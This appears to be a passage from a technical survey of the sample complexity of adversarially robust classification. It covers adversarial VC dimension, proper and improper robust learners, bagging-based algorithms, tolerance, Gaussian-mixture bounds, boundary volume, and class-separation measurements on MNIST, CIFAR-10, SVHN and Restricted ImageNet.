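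For linear classifiers and $\ell_p$ attacks, the adversarial VC dimension is $d+1$, the same as without an attacker. To see why it cannot be larger, we scale each weight vector to have dual norm 1. The score $s_i = y_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle - b)$ is then the signed distance from example $i$ to the boundary in the attacker's norm. Apart from ties, the classifier is robust on that example exactly when $s_i > r$.

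Now take more than $d+1$ examples. Their scores depend linearly on only $d+1$ numbers, the weights and the threshold, so some nonzero vector $u$ is perpendicular to every possible vector of scores. Choose the sign of $u$ so that its entries add up to at least zero. Then

$$\sum_i u_i\,(s_i - r) = -r\sum_i u_i \le 0.$$

A classifier that was robust on exactly the examples with $u_i > 0$ would make this sum positive, so no linear classifier can produce that pattern of errors.

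This result justifies robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Cullina and colleagues show that, for linear classifiers, order $d\log(d/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to bring RERM's robust loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If some linear classifier is perfectly robust, standard VC theory reduces this to order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$.

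For other classes, the adversarial VC dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. Consider classifiers on the integer points of the plane that each label one point +1 and all others −1. Their VC dimension is 1, because no classifier labels two points +1. Now let an $\ell_\infty$ attacker move inputs by up to 1, and take the negative examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A classifier whose positive point is (0, 0) fails on both examples, because the attacker can move either one to that point. With the positive point at (0, 1) it fails only on the first, at (1, 0) only on the second, and at (1, 1) on neither. All four error patterns occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. The same construction in $d$ dimensions gives at least $d$.

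### Classes that defeat every proper learner

A larger adversarial VC dimension raises the number of examples that RERM may need. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) found a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, no matter how many examples it has.

Suppose the learner will receive $m$ examples. Take $3m$ positive points whose perturbation balls do not overlap. For each choice of $m$ of these points, the class contains a classifier that mislabels one input in each of their balls and labels everything else +1. No two classifiers mislabel the same input. The data are uniformly distributed over $2m$ of the points, so the classifier that errs only in the balls around the other $m$ has zero robust loss.

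After $m$ examples, the learner cannot tell which of the unseen points belong to the distribution. A proper learner must output a classifier with $m$ vulnerable points. Even if these are all unseen, on average at least half of them belong to the distribution, so the expected robust loss is at least 1/4. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro combine such constructions for every $m$ into a single class, so collecting more data doesn't help.

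An improper learner can solve the version for a given $m$ by taking a majority vote of any three classifiers in the class. No two of them mislabel the same input, so the vote is correct everywhere.

This example uses ordinary balls as perturbation sets but an artificial class. The later example in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' paper on tolerance uses linear classifiers but artificial perturbation sets. Neither problem arises for linear classifiers with $\ell_p$ balls, because the adversarial VC dimension is finite.

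Montasser and colleagues also proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension. Their algorithm runs RERM on every small subset of the training sample. It then replaces each example with all its perturbations, groups together those that no resulting classifier labels differently, and keeps one representative of each group. Finally, boosting combines classifiers, giving more weight to representatives that earlier ones misclassified, until the majority vote is correct on every representative.

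Up to logarithmic factors, this takes $v\,v^*/\varepsilon$ examples, where $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension. The dual reverses the roles of points and classifiers, so $v^*$ is the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of labels occurs at some point in the input space. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions, one for each combination of labels, but three lines create at most seven regions, fewer than the eight required. So $v^*$ is 2 for lines in the plane, and $d$ for linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions.

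For some other classes $v^*$ is as large as $2^{v+1}-1$, which is 2,047 when $v = 10$. The 2019 bound is then exponential in the VC dimension. The algorithm also runs RERM about $n^v$ times, which is $10^{30}$ runs when $v = 10$ and there are 1,000 examples.

### Voting over bootstrap samples

In August 2026, Montasser replaced this procedure with bagging, a much older method that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. The robust version repeats three steps:

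1. Choose a random number $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$.
2. Draw $t$ examples, with replacement, from the first $t$ training examples.
3. Run RERM on them.

After on the order of $v^* + \log(1/\delta)$ repetitions, the algorithm outputs the majority vote. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust loss of this vote is of order $(v + \log(1/\delta))/n$.

The vote helps because an attacker has to fool half of the classifiers with the same perturbed input. For a large share of inputs, a single classifier from RERM may be wrong somewhere in the ball around the input, as in the class that proper learners cannot robustly learn. But different classifiers can be wrong at different points in the ball.

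Montasser fixes one perturbation $\varphi(x)$ for each input $x$ before drawing any training data. Judging classifiers only at $\varphi(x)$ is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most $v$, and RERM makes no mistakes at $\varphi(x)$ on its training examples. Among classifiers trained on many different samples, some share is wrong at $\varphi(x)$. Ordinary learning theory shows that the square of this share, averaged over test examples, is of order $v/n$. This holds for every $\varphi$, including the one that picks the perturbation that fools the most classifiers. The attacker can therefore fool half of the classifiers on only a fraction of order $v/n$ of examples.

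Montasser also shows that the number of training runs cannot always be smaller. For every $v$ there are classes with $v^* = 2^{v+1}-1$ that are hard for an algorithm that can access the class only through RERM. If it makes fewer than $v^*$ calls, its robust loss can exceed 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, regardless of the sample size. With so few classifiers, there is always a pair of inputs that have opposite correct labels but get the same label from each returned classifier, so the learner can only guess which is which. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three classifiers is enough.

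The lower bound does not cover linear classifiers attacked within $\ell_p$ balls. For these, a single run of RERM is within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate.

### The counting argument

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same rate in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Their algorithm, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset of the training sample and takes a majority vote over the $2^n$ results. The analysis is mostly a counting argument.

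As in the proof of the SVM bound, we take $n+1$ examples. We assume that some classifier in the class is robust on all of them. Let $q$ be the number of examples that the algorithm would each get wrong if it trained on the other $n$. For each such example $i$, we choose a perturbed input $z_i$ at which the vote is wrong.

The vote without example $i$ is wrong at $z_i$, so at least half of the subsets that omit $i$ produce classifiers that are wrong at $z_i$. Half of all subsets omit $i$, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce such a classifier. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at no fewer than $q/4$ of the $q$ chosen inputs. For the average to be this high, at least $1/16$ of the subsets must produce a classifier that is wrong at $q/5$ or more of these inputs.

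These classifiers cannot all make different patterns of errors. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $v$ produces at most $(eq/v)^v$ patterns on $q$ inputs when $q \ge v$. Some single pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least a fraction

$$\frac{1}{16\,(eq/v)^v}$$

of all subsets.

But any subset that contains example $i$ produces a classifier that is robust on it, and therefore correct at $z_i$. Every subset that produces the pattern must omit all the examples on which the pattern has an error. There are at least $q/5$ of these, and only a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets, or less, omits them all. Comparing the two fractions gives

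$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^v.$$

The left side grows exponentially with $q$ and the right side only as a power of $q$, so $q$ cannot be much larger than $v$. Working out the numbers gives $q \le 60v$, and hence

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_r] \le \frac{60\,v}{n+1}.$$

The attacker matters at only one step of this proof, where a classifier trained on example $i$ is correct at $z_i$. That step holds for perturbation sets of any size or shape, so the bound does too. But the constant is large. For linear classifiers in 3,072 dimensions, guaranteeing an expected robust loss of 1% takes about 18 million examples.

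Training on $2^n$ subsets is impossible in practice, but Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a random selection of subsets is enough. The number of subsets selected grows with $v^*$, and all the training runs can proceed in parallel. They also give a proper version for classes in which, for every majority vote, some member agrees with the vote wherever fewer than a fraction $1/k$ of the voters dissent. This version needs at most $O(k\log k)$ times as many examples.

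In the agnostic setting, no classifier in the class need be perfectly robust, and the learner aims for the lowest robust loss in the class, $\mathcal{L}_r^*$. Hanneke and Shaeiri then choose the voting threshold with held-out examples instead of fixing it at one half. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess over $\mathcal{L}_r^*$ is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{L}_r^*\,(v+\log(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

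If $\mathcal{L}_r^*$ is 1% and there are 10,000 examples per unit of VC dimension, the excess is about 0.1%, ignoring constants and the $\log(1/\delta)$ term. Montasser's agnostic bound, of order $\sqrt{v\log^2 n/n}$, is above 1% for the same numbers.

Both of Hanneke and Shaeiri's rates match those of ordinary learning up to constant factors. No bound that covers all attackers can do better, because ordinary learning is the special case where the attacker cannot move anything. For linear classifiers and $\ell_p$ balls, the improvement over the 2018 result is only logarithmic. The new theorems matter more for other classes and irregular perturbation sets.

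### Two different comparisons

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness "incurs no additional distribution-free statistical cost". Yet Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that it can raise the expected loss by a factor of order $d$. Both results are correct. The worst-case theorem compares the distribution that is hardest to learn accurately with the one that is hardest to learn robustly, and the two may differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare the two tasks on the same data, which are easy to learn accurately.

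A distribution that is hard in both senses has $d$ points, one on each coordinate axis at distance $R$ from the origin, with a random half of them labelled +1. One point has most of the probability, and the others share the rest, which is a few times $\varepsilon$. The label of one point gives almost no information about the labels of the others, so a learner has to see most of the rare points to reach loss $\varepsilon$, which takes order $d/\varepsilon$ examples.

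An attacker does not make this harder if $R$ is large compared with $r$. Some linear classifier then separates the whole balls, and each labelled point the learner sees gives the correct label for its entire ball. The margin is $R/\sqrt d$ and the squared aspect ratio is $2d$, so the margin bound is also no better than order $d/\varepsilon$.

On the parallel segments, by contrast, the squared aspect ratio is only about 61, and the number of examples needed grows with $d$ only when there is an attacker. Worst-case theory cannot show this gap, because accuracy without an attacker already requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples in the worst case.

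The guarantees for linear classifiers are, ignoring constants:

| Data | Examples for accuracy | Examples for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| any distribution that some linear classifier separates robustly | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| aspect ratio $\rho$, robust margin possibly zero | $\min\{d,\rho^2\}/\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| robust aspect ratio $\rho_r$ | $\min\{d,\rho^2\}/\varepsilon$ | $\min\{d,\rho_r^2\}/\varepsilon$ |

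Suppose $d = 100{,}000$ and the target robust loss is 0.01. For data with a robust aspect ratio of 20, the margin guarantee requires $20^2/0.01 = 40{,}000$ examples. The worst-case guarantee, which depends on the data only through the dimension, requires $100{,}000/0.01$, or 10 million, which is 250 times as many.

A robust aspect ratio of 20 in 100,000 dimensions requires a robust margin at least 32 times the attack radius against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, but not against a Euclidean one.

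If the robust margin is zero, the larger number of examples can be necessary. On the segments in 100,000 dimensions, with an $\ell_\infty$ attacker and a target loss of 0.001, learning an accurate classifier takes about 61,000 examples, ignoring constants, and learning a robust one takes about 50 million.

"No additional cost" also refers only to the number of examples needed to approach the best robust loss in the class. That loss may be far above the best standard loss, and more data cannot reduce it. The theorem applies to votes over many robustly trained classifiers, but a single model may still overfit during adversarial training.

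### Tolerance

Before 2026, the exponential bounds led several researchers to relax the problem. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, observe that people who specify an attack radius rarely know precisely which perturbations count as small. It then makes little sense to insist on matching the best classifier at exactly that radius. Their tolerant criterion compares the learner with the best classifier at a larger radius:

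$$\mathcal{L}_r(A_S,\mathcal{D}) \le \min_{f}\,\mathcal{L}_{(1+\alpha)r}(f,\mathcal{D}) + \varepsilon.$$

The minimum runs over the classifiers in the class, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance.

Tolerance allows simple methods to work. One algorithm by Ashtiani and colleagues adds random perturbations to the training data, trains an ordinary classifier and then labels each new input by a majority vote over nearby points. This method can fail without tolerance, but with it the number of examples needed is linear in $v$, with a factor of $(1+1/\alpha)^{O(d)}$ that makes the method impractical for images. Their second, more complicated algorithm needs about $v\,d\log(1+1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and also covers the agnostic setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later reached a similar bound with a variant of RERM for classes with sufficiently smooth boundaries.

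In 2025, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, by the three researchers who had introduced tolerance, removed the smoothness condition. When some classifier is perfectly robust at the larger radius $(1+\alpha)r$, their learner runs RERM once at that radius. It then gives each input the label that the resulting classifier assigns to most of the ball of radius $\alpha r$ around it.

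If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some point within $r$ of an example, the original one must be wrong on at least half of the small ball around that point. The small ball lies entirely within the example's larger ball of radius $(1+\alpha)r$. Isolated mistakes therefore do no harm, and only a mislabelled region with at least a fraction

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\right)^d$$

of the larger ball's volume can matter. A finite set of test points in each ball is enough to detect every such region. The logarithm of the number of test points enters the sample complexity, which is of order

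$$\frac{v\,\big(\log v + d\log(1+1/\alpha)\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

up to further logarithmic factors. With 3,072 coordinates and $\alpha = 0.1$, the term $d\log(1+1/\alpha)$ is about 7,400.

Montasser removed this term in 2026. A classifier's loss at radius $r$ is never higher than at $(1+\alpha)r$, so a learner that competes with the best classifier at $r$ also meets the tolerant goal.

Tolerance still has a computational advantage. The 2025 learner calls RERM once, whereas without tolerance some classes require at least $v^*$ calls. But even with tolerance, the learner generally has to be improper. The 2025 paper gives a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn tolerantly, even though the perturbation sets are ordinary balls.

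Work on fast algorithms also involves slack in the radius. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes a recent method that takes a classifier with supposedly few inputs near its boundary and either rejects it or returns a similar classifier that provably has few such inputs. The method works for any data distribution, but the guaranteed radius shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for inputs with $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates. The paper's own algorithm avoids this loss by assuming Gaussian inputs.

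Tolerance resembles a robust margin because both can provide room beyond the attack radius. If data have robust margin $\gamma_r$ against a Euclidean attacker, some linear classifier is perfectly robust at radius $r+\gamma_r$, which corresponds to a tolerance of $\alpha = \gamma_r/r$. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the same margin may provide a tolerance as small as $\gamma_r/(r\sqrt d)$.

The two quantities measure this room on different scales. Tolerance is relative to the attack radius, while the margin bound depends on the robust margin relative to the diameter of the data. Take two datasets of diameter 10 and a Euclidean attacker:

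| Ordinary margin | Attack radius $r$ | Robust margin | Available tolerance $\alpha$ | $\rho_r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | about 1 million |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 576 |

The first dataset has twice the tolerance, but its margin bound is more than 1,700 times worse.

A large tolerance also does not reduce the number of examples below the worst case. In the example with one point on each axis, increasing $R$ allows any value of $\alpha$, yet learning still takes order $d/\varepsilon$ examples. A small robust aspect ratio rules out such distributions. However, tolerance applies to any class of classifiers and to overlapping data, for which the robust margin does not exist.

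## Calculations for Gaussian data, where classes overlap

A Gaussian distribution gives nonzero probability to every region of space. If both classes are Gaussian, examples of either class can occur anywhere, so the robust neighbourhood of each class is the whole space. No boundary separates the two classes at any radius, even $r = 0$, so the robust margin does not exist. But the best possible losses still have exact formulas, in which a ratio of distance to noise replaces the margin.

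In the usual model, the labels $y = \pm 1$ are equally likely. Inputs with label $y$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

### The robust signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose first that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so that every coordinate has independent noise of variance 1. Take a linear classifier with threshold 0 and a weight vector $w$ of length 1. The signed distance $y\langle w,x\rangle$ of a random example from the boundary is then normally distributed with mean $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ and variance 1. As with separated data, the attacker can reduce this distance by exactly $r\|w\|_q$. With $\bar\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the robust loss is

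$$\mathcal{L}_r = \bar\Phi\big(\langle w,\mu\rangle - r\|w\|_q\big).$$

The best $w$ maximises the expression in brackets. If the maximum is positive, it equals the robust margin of a dataset that contains only the two means, even though the classes themselves have no robust margin.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, extend this to any covariance matrix by measuring distances in units of the noise. They define a standard and an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, here $s$ and $s_r$:

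$$s = 2\sqrt{\mu^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu}, \qquad s_r = 2\min_{\|z\|_p \le r}\sqrt{(\mu - z)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)}.$$

The lowest possible standard loss is $\bar\Phi(s/2)$, and the lowest possible robust loss is $\bar\Phi(s_r/2)$.

For example, let $\Sigma$ be the identity, each mean be at distance 2 from the origin, and the attacker's Euclidean radius be 1. Then $s = 4$ and $s_r = 2$. The lowest possible standard loss is 2.3%, and the lowest possible robust loss is 15.9%.

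No classifier can do better. Let $z$ be the shift that achieves the minimum in the formula for $s_r$. The attacker can subtract $z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one, which produces two Gaussian classes with means $\mu - z$ and $-(\mu - z)$. The best standard loss on these shifted classes is $\bar\Phi(s_r/2)$, so the robust loss on the original classes cannot be lower.

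Two distributions with the same standard ratio can have different robust ratios. Dan and colleagues compare two distributions with identity covariance under an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $r = 6/\sqrt d$. One has its mean at $(6, 0, \dots, 0)$ and the other at $(6/\sqrt d, \dots, 6/\sqrt d)$, so both have $s = 12$. In 3,072 dimensions, the best robust loss for the first is about two in a billion. For the second, the attacker can move both class means to the origin, and no classifier does better than guessing.

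In the example with means at distance 2, the same boundary minimises both the standard and robust losses when the classes are equal in size. If 90% of examples are positive, the best standard classifier places its boundary 0.55 from the midpoint, towards the negative class, and the best robust classifier places it 1.10 away. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that no classifier minimises both losses when Gaussian classes are imbalanced.

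### How fast a learner approaches the best robust loss

Since the best loss is above zero, the natural measure of progress is the excess loss, the amount by which a learned classifier exceeds the best possible one. Dan and colleagues use a simple algorithm:

1. Estimate $\mu$ by averaging $y_ix_i$ over the sample, and estimate $\Sigma$ from the same examples.
2. Find the permitted shift $\hat z$ that brings the estimated mean $\hat\mu$ closest to the origin, in units of the estimated noise.
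3. Output the linear classifier with weights $\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu - \hat z)$.

Its excess robust loss is at most of order

$$s_r\,e^{-s_r^2/8}\cdot\frac dn .$$

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this for every distribution with the same $s_r$, apart from lower-order terms in the exponent. The proof uses the same shift as before to show that learning robustly at robust ratio $s_r$ is at least as hard as learning accurately from Gaussian classes whose standard ratio is $s_r$.

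The second step of the algorithm is necessary. Dan and colleagues ran a simulation in 50 dimensions with an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, $r = 0.1$, and 50 to 12,800 examples. In one setting, the mean was $(1.1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$, so the attacker could cancel every coordinate except the first. The best classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a robust loss of 15.9%. A classifier that simply uses $\hat\mu$ as its weights cannot get below a robust loss of about 20%, however much data it has.

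For standard loss, the rate has the same form with $s$ in place of $s_r$. The attacker therefore increases the excess loss by a factor of roughly $e^{(s^2 - s_r^2)/8}$. For identity covariance and Euclidean attacks with $r$ below $\|\mu\|_2$, this equals

$$e^{\,r\|\mu\|_2 - r^2/2}.$$

In the example with $\|\mu\|_2 = 2$ and $r = 1$, the factor is 4.5. In general, the factor stays bounded if $r$ is at most of order $1/\|\mu\|_2$. It can grow as a power of $d$ once $r\|\mu\|_2$ is of order $\log d$, and exponentially in $d$ for even larger means and radii.

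These bounds apply when $n$ grows and $d$ stays fixed. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi for the case where both grow in proportion. The earliest result on Gaussian classes concerns sample sizes much smaller than $d$.

### One example or √d examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, chose a model in which a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The covariance is $\sigma^2$ times the identity, the mean $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, and the noise level $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. Given one example $(x, y)$, the linear classifier with weights $yx$ has a standard loss of at most 1% with high probability.

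This works even though the noise in that example is much longer than $\theta$. When the classifier scores a new example, the two copies of $\theta$ contribute $\|\theta\|_2^2 = d$. The two noise vectors point in unrelated directions, so their inner product has a typical size of $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, which is a small fraction of $d$.

Noise in the weights helps an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can lower the score by $r\|w\|_1$. This is of order $r\sigma d$ when noise dominates the weights, and it exceeds the signal $d$ once $r$ is above order $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples divides this noise by $\sqrt n$, so a robust classifier needs $n$ of order $r^2\sigma^2$, or $r^2\sqrt d$ at the highest permitted noise level. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for a robust loss of 1%, for $r$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$.

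The constants matter at realistic sizes. Let $d = 3{,}072$, let every coordinate of $\theta$ be 1 or −1, and let $\sigma = 4.5$. A classifier built from one example typically has a standard loss of about 0.4%. At $r = 0.25$ its robust loss is about 42%, but averaging four examples reduces the robust loss to about 0.5%. Here $\sqrt d$ is about 55, but the factor $r^2$ is only 1/16.

For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw $\theta$ at random from a standard Gaussian and set $\sigma$ to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. They prove that every learning algorithm has an expected robust loss of at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$ if

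$$n \le c\,\frac{r^2\sqrt d}{\log d}.$$

As in the lower bound for separable data, the proof works with the distribution of $\theta$ given the sample. The learner's best estimate of $\theta$ then has coordinates of typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. If none of them exceeds $r$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the estimate from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Given only the sample, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can beat guessing on average. The attacker uses one fixed shift for each class, so the bound also applies if the class means move by that amount between training and testing.

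When $r$ is constant, robust learning in this model thus needs about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as accurate learning, up to a logarithmic factor. *Robust Alignment* (2026) notes that unlabelled examples can replace many of the extra labelled ones.

The gap depends on the shape of the noise. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, each matching the class's pattern with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$. For $\tau$ of order $d^{-1/4}$, one example is again enough for accuracy, and linear classifiers need order $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $r$ of order $\tau$. But a nonlinear classifier can first round every coordinate to 1 or −1, which undoes any attack with $r < 1$, so one example is enough for robustness too.

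### Where the gaps come from

Bhattacharjee and colleagues rewrite the rates of Dan and colleagues in terms of the best possible losses, $L_{\text{rob}}$ and $L_{\text{std}}$. Ignoring lower-order factors, the excess robust loss is of order $L_{\text{rob}}\,d/n$ and the excess standard loss is of order $L_{\text{std}}\,d/n$. Both rates share the factor $d/n$, so the gap between them is the ratio $L_{\text{rob}}/L_{\text{std}}$. A gap of order $d$ requires the best robust classifier to make about $d$ times as many errors as the best standard one. On linearly $r$-separable data both best losses are zero, and the argument gives no gap.

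*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows the role of this difference for linear transformers, which learn a task from labelled examples in their input. It considers means at a distance of order $\sqrt d$ from the origin and an attacker strong enough to cancel all but a constant part of that distance. One example is enough for near-optimal standard loss, but near-optimal robust loss takes order $\sqrt d$ examples.

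Suppose $d = 3{,}072$, the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, and each class mean is at distance $\sqrt d \approx 55.4$ from the origin. A Euclidean attack of radius 53.4 leaves a distance of 2, so the best robust loss is 2.3%. A classifier based on the average of $n$ examples points slightly away from the best direction, which reduces the distance by about $\sqrt d/(2n)$. This reduction is harmless without an attack, even at $n = 1$, but under the attack the robust loss is about 72% with ten examples and 4.2% with a hundred.

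One might hope to recover the lower bound for separable data by moving the Gaussian classes far apart, so that they hardly overlap. With identity covariance and a Euclidean attacker of radius 1, the best losses are:

| Distance of each mean from the origin | Best standard loss | Best robust loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.13% | 43 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 2.9 in 10 million | 290 |
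| 10 | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$ | 15,000 |

Both losses approach zero, but their ratio grows without limit, so the data do not approach the separable case, where the two losses are equal. The lower bound also becomes weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a sample looks linearly $r$-separable when $n$ is of order $1/L_{\text{rob}}$ or less. Substituting $L_{\text{rob}} = 1/n$ into the bound $L_{\text{rob}}\,d/n$ gives $d/n^2$. For means at distance 6 and $d = 3{,}072$, this sample size is about 3.5 million. The Gaussian bound is then of order $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$, whereas a bound of order $d/n$ would be about $9 \times 10^{-4}$.

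This explanation fits the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues less well. In the case with $\sigma = 4.5$ and $r = 0.25$, the best robust loss is about $10^{-20}$, but one training example is not enough to get close to it. For large $d$, discarding the extremely rare examples near the best boundary would make the data linearly $r$-separable and hardly change the lower bound. The difficulty here is finding the robust classifier, as it is on separable data.

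This result is still weaker than the one for separable data, where the gap is of order $d$ at a constant aspect ratio. Here the inputs have length of order $d^{3/4}$ and lie at a distance of order $\sqrt d$ from the best boundary, so the squared aspect ratio is of order $\sqrt d$. The classical margin bound would therefore require order $\sqrt d$ examples for accuracy alone, and Schmidt and colleagues note that such bounds cannot reveal the gap they found.

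### Boundary volume

A margin requires every example to be far from the boundary. A weaker requirement is that few examples are close to it. Lange and colleagues define the boundary volume of a classifier $f$ as the probability that a random input lies within Euclidean distance $r$ of a point that $f$ labels differently:

$$\mathrm{Bdry}_r(f) = \Pr\big[\,f(x + z) \ne f(x) \text{ for some } \|z\|_2 \le r\,\big].$$

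If a linear boundary separates the classes with a margin greater than $r$, its boundary volume is zero. For Gaussian classes with means at distance 2 from the boundary and $r = 1$, the best linear classifier has a boundary volume of 15.7%. The robust loss is at most the standard loss plus the boundary volume. Here that bound is 18.0%, and the robust loss is 15.9%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a boundary volume of zero, so a small boundary volume alone doesn't make a classifier useful.

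Lange and colleagues assume that all inputs together follow one standard Gaussian distribution, rather than one Gaussian per class, and they allow any labels. They compare their learner with every classifier whose boundary volume is at most $Kr$ at all radii $r$. Linear classifiers satisfy this with $K = 0.8$. For $K \ge 1$, let $\mathrm{opt}_K$ be the lowest standard loss of any such classifier. Their algorithm takes a radius $r$ and an accuracy $\varepsilon$, and with high probability outputs a classifier $h$ with

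$$\mathcal{L}(h,\mathcal{D}) \le \mathrm{opt}_K + O(\varepsilon), \qquad \mathrm{Bdry}_r(h) \le O(Kr).$$

Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, its running time is

$$d^{\,K^2/\varepsilon^2 \,+\, K^4r^2/\varepsilon^4}.$$

When $Kr$ is at most of order $\varepsilon$, the running time simplifies to $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$. Setting $\varepsilon = Kr$ gives a robust loss of at most $\mathrm{opt}_K + O(Kr)$ in time $d^{1/r^2}$, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

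The result is about computation as well as accuracy. Earlier algorithms could match the accuracy of the best classifier in this class, but they output the sign of a polynomial, which can change label many times within a short distance. One could try to fit a polynomial that varies little within distance $r$ of most inputs, but finding the largest value of a polynomial on a ball is computationally intractable in general. Lange and colleagues avoid this search with an additional coordinate $a$, which stands for distance:

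1. Fit a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ so that $Q(x,0)$ is close to the labels, here coded as 0 and 1.
2. Require $Q$ to rise at least as fast in $a$ as it changes in any direction of $x$. Every value of $Q(\cdot,0)$ within distance $r$ of $x$ then lies between $Q(x,-r)$ and $Q(x,r)$.
3. Require the average width of this interval to be at most of order $Kr$.
4. Turn the polynomial into labels with a threshold between 0 and 1. An attacker can change the label of $x$ only if the threshold falls inside the interval for $x$, so a random threshold is vulnerable on a fraction of inputs of order $Kr$.

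The full algorithm enforces the second condition only approximately and compensates by smoothing the polynomial with Gaussian noise. It then divides the space into parallel strips and uses one of three thresholds in each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the additional coordinate.

The value of $K$, and with it the running time, depends on the shape of the boundary:

| Classifiers | $K$, up to a constant | Running time when $Kr$ is at most of order $\varepsilon$ |
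|---|---|---|
| Euclidean balls | 1 | $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ |
| intersections of $m$ linear classifiers | $\sqrt{\log m}$ | $d^{(\log m)/\varepsilon^2}$ |
| any combination of $m$ linear classifiers | $m$ | $d^{m^2/\varepsilon^2}$ |
| convex sets | $d^{1/4}$ | $d^{\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2}$ |

These running times are far from practical, since the exponent is of order 100 when $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But a broad family of algorithms uses only estimated averages over the data, and a known lower bound for this family has the same form, $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$, even when the learned classifier need not be robust. For small radii, robustness therefore adds little to the computation already needed for accuracy.

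This result depends on the Gaussian assumption. Lange and colleagues note that without any assumption about the inputs, learning this class can require exponentially many examples. The inputs could be exponentially many points at a constant distance from one another, with arbitrary labels. As in the worst-case example with one point on each coordinate axis, a robust classifier would exist, but a learner would have to see most of the points to find it.

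## Measurements of class separation in image datasets

The large-margin guarantees assume that classes stay apart under attack, while the Gaussian calculations assume that they overlap. To see which assumption is closer to real data, Yang and colleagues measured how close images with different labels come to each other in four widely used datasets.

### Distances between images with different labels

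They scaled pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. For every training and test image, they ran an exact search for the nearest training image with a different label. An attacker with radius $r$ can turn two images into the same input if they are at most $2r$ apart, so the smallest of these distances has to exceed $2r$.

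| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by twice the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

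All four datasets pass, SVHN by the smallest factor. The measurements in the last two rows exclude a few images. One SVHN training image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image. They also removed two noisy images and three pairs of duplicates, labelled both as cats and as dogs, from Restricted ImageNet.

With the duplicates included, the smallest distance is zero, and no classifier can label both copies correctly. But removing three of SVHN's 73,257 training images is enough to separate the rest, so a robust classifier needs to fail on at most 0.004% of the training set.

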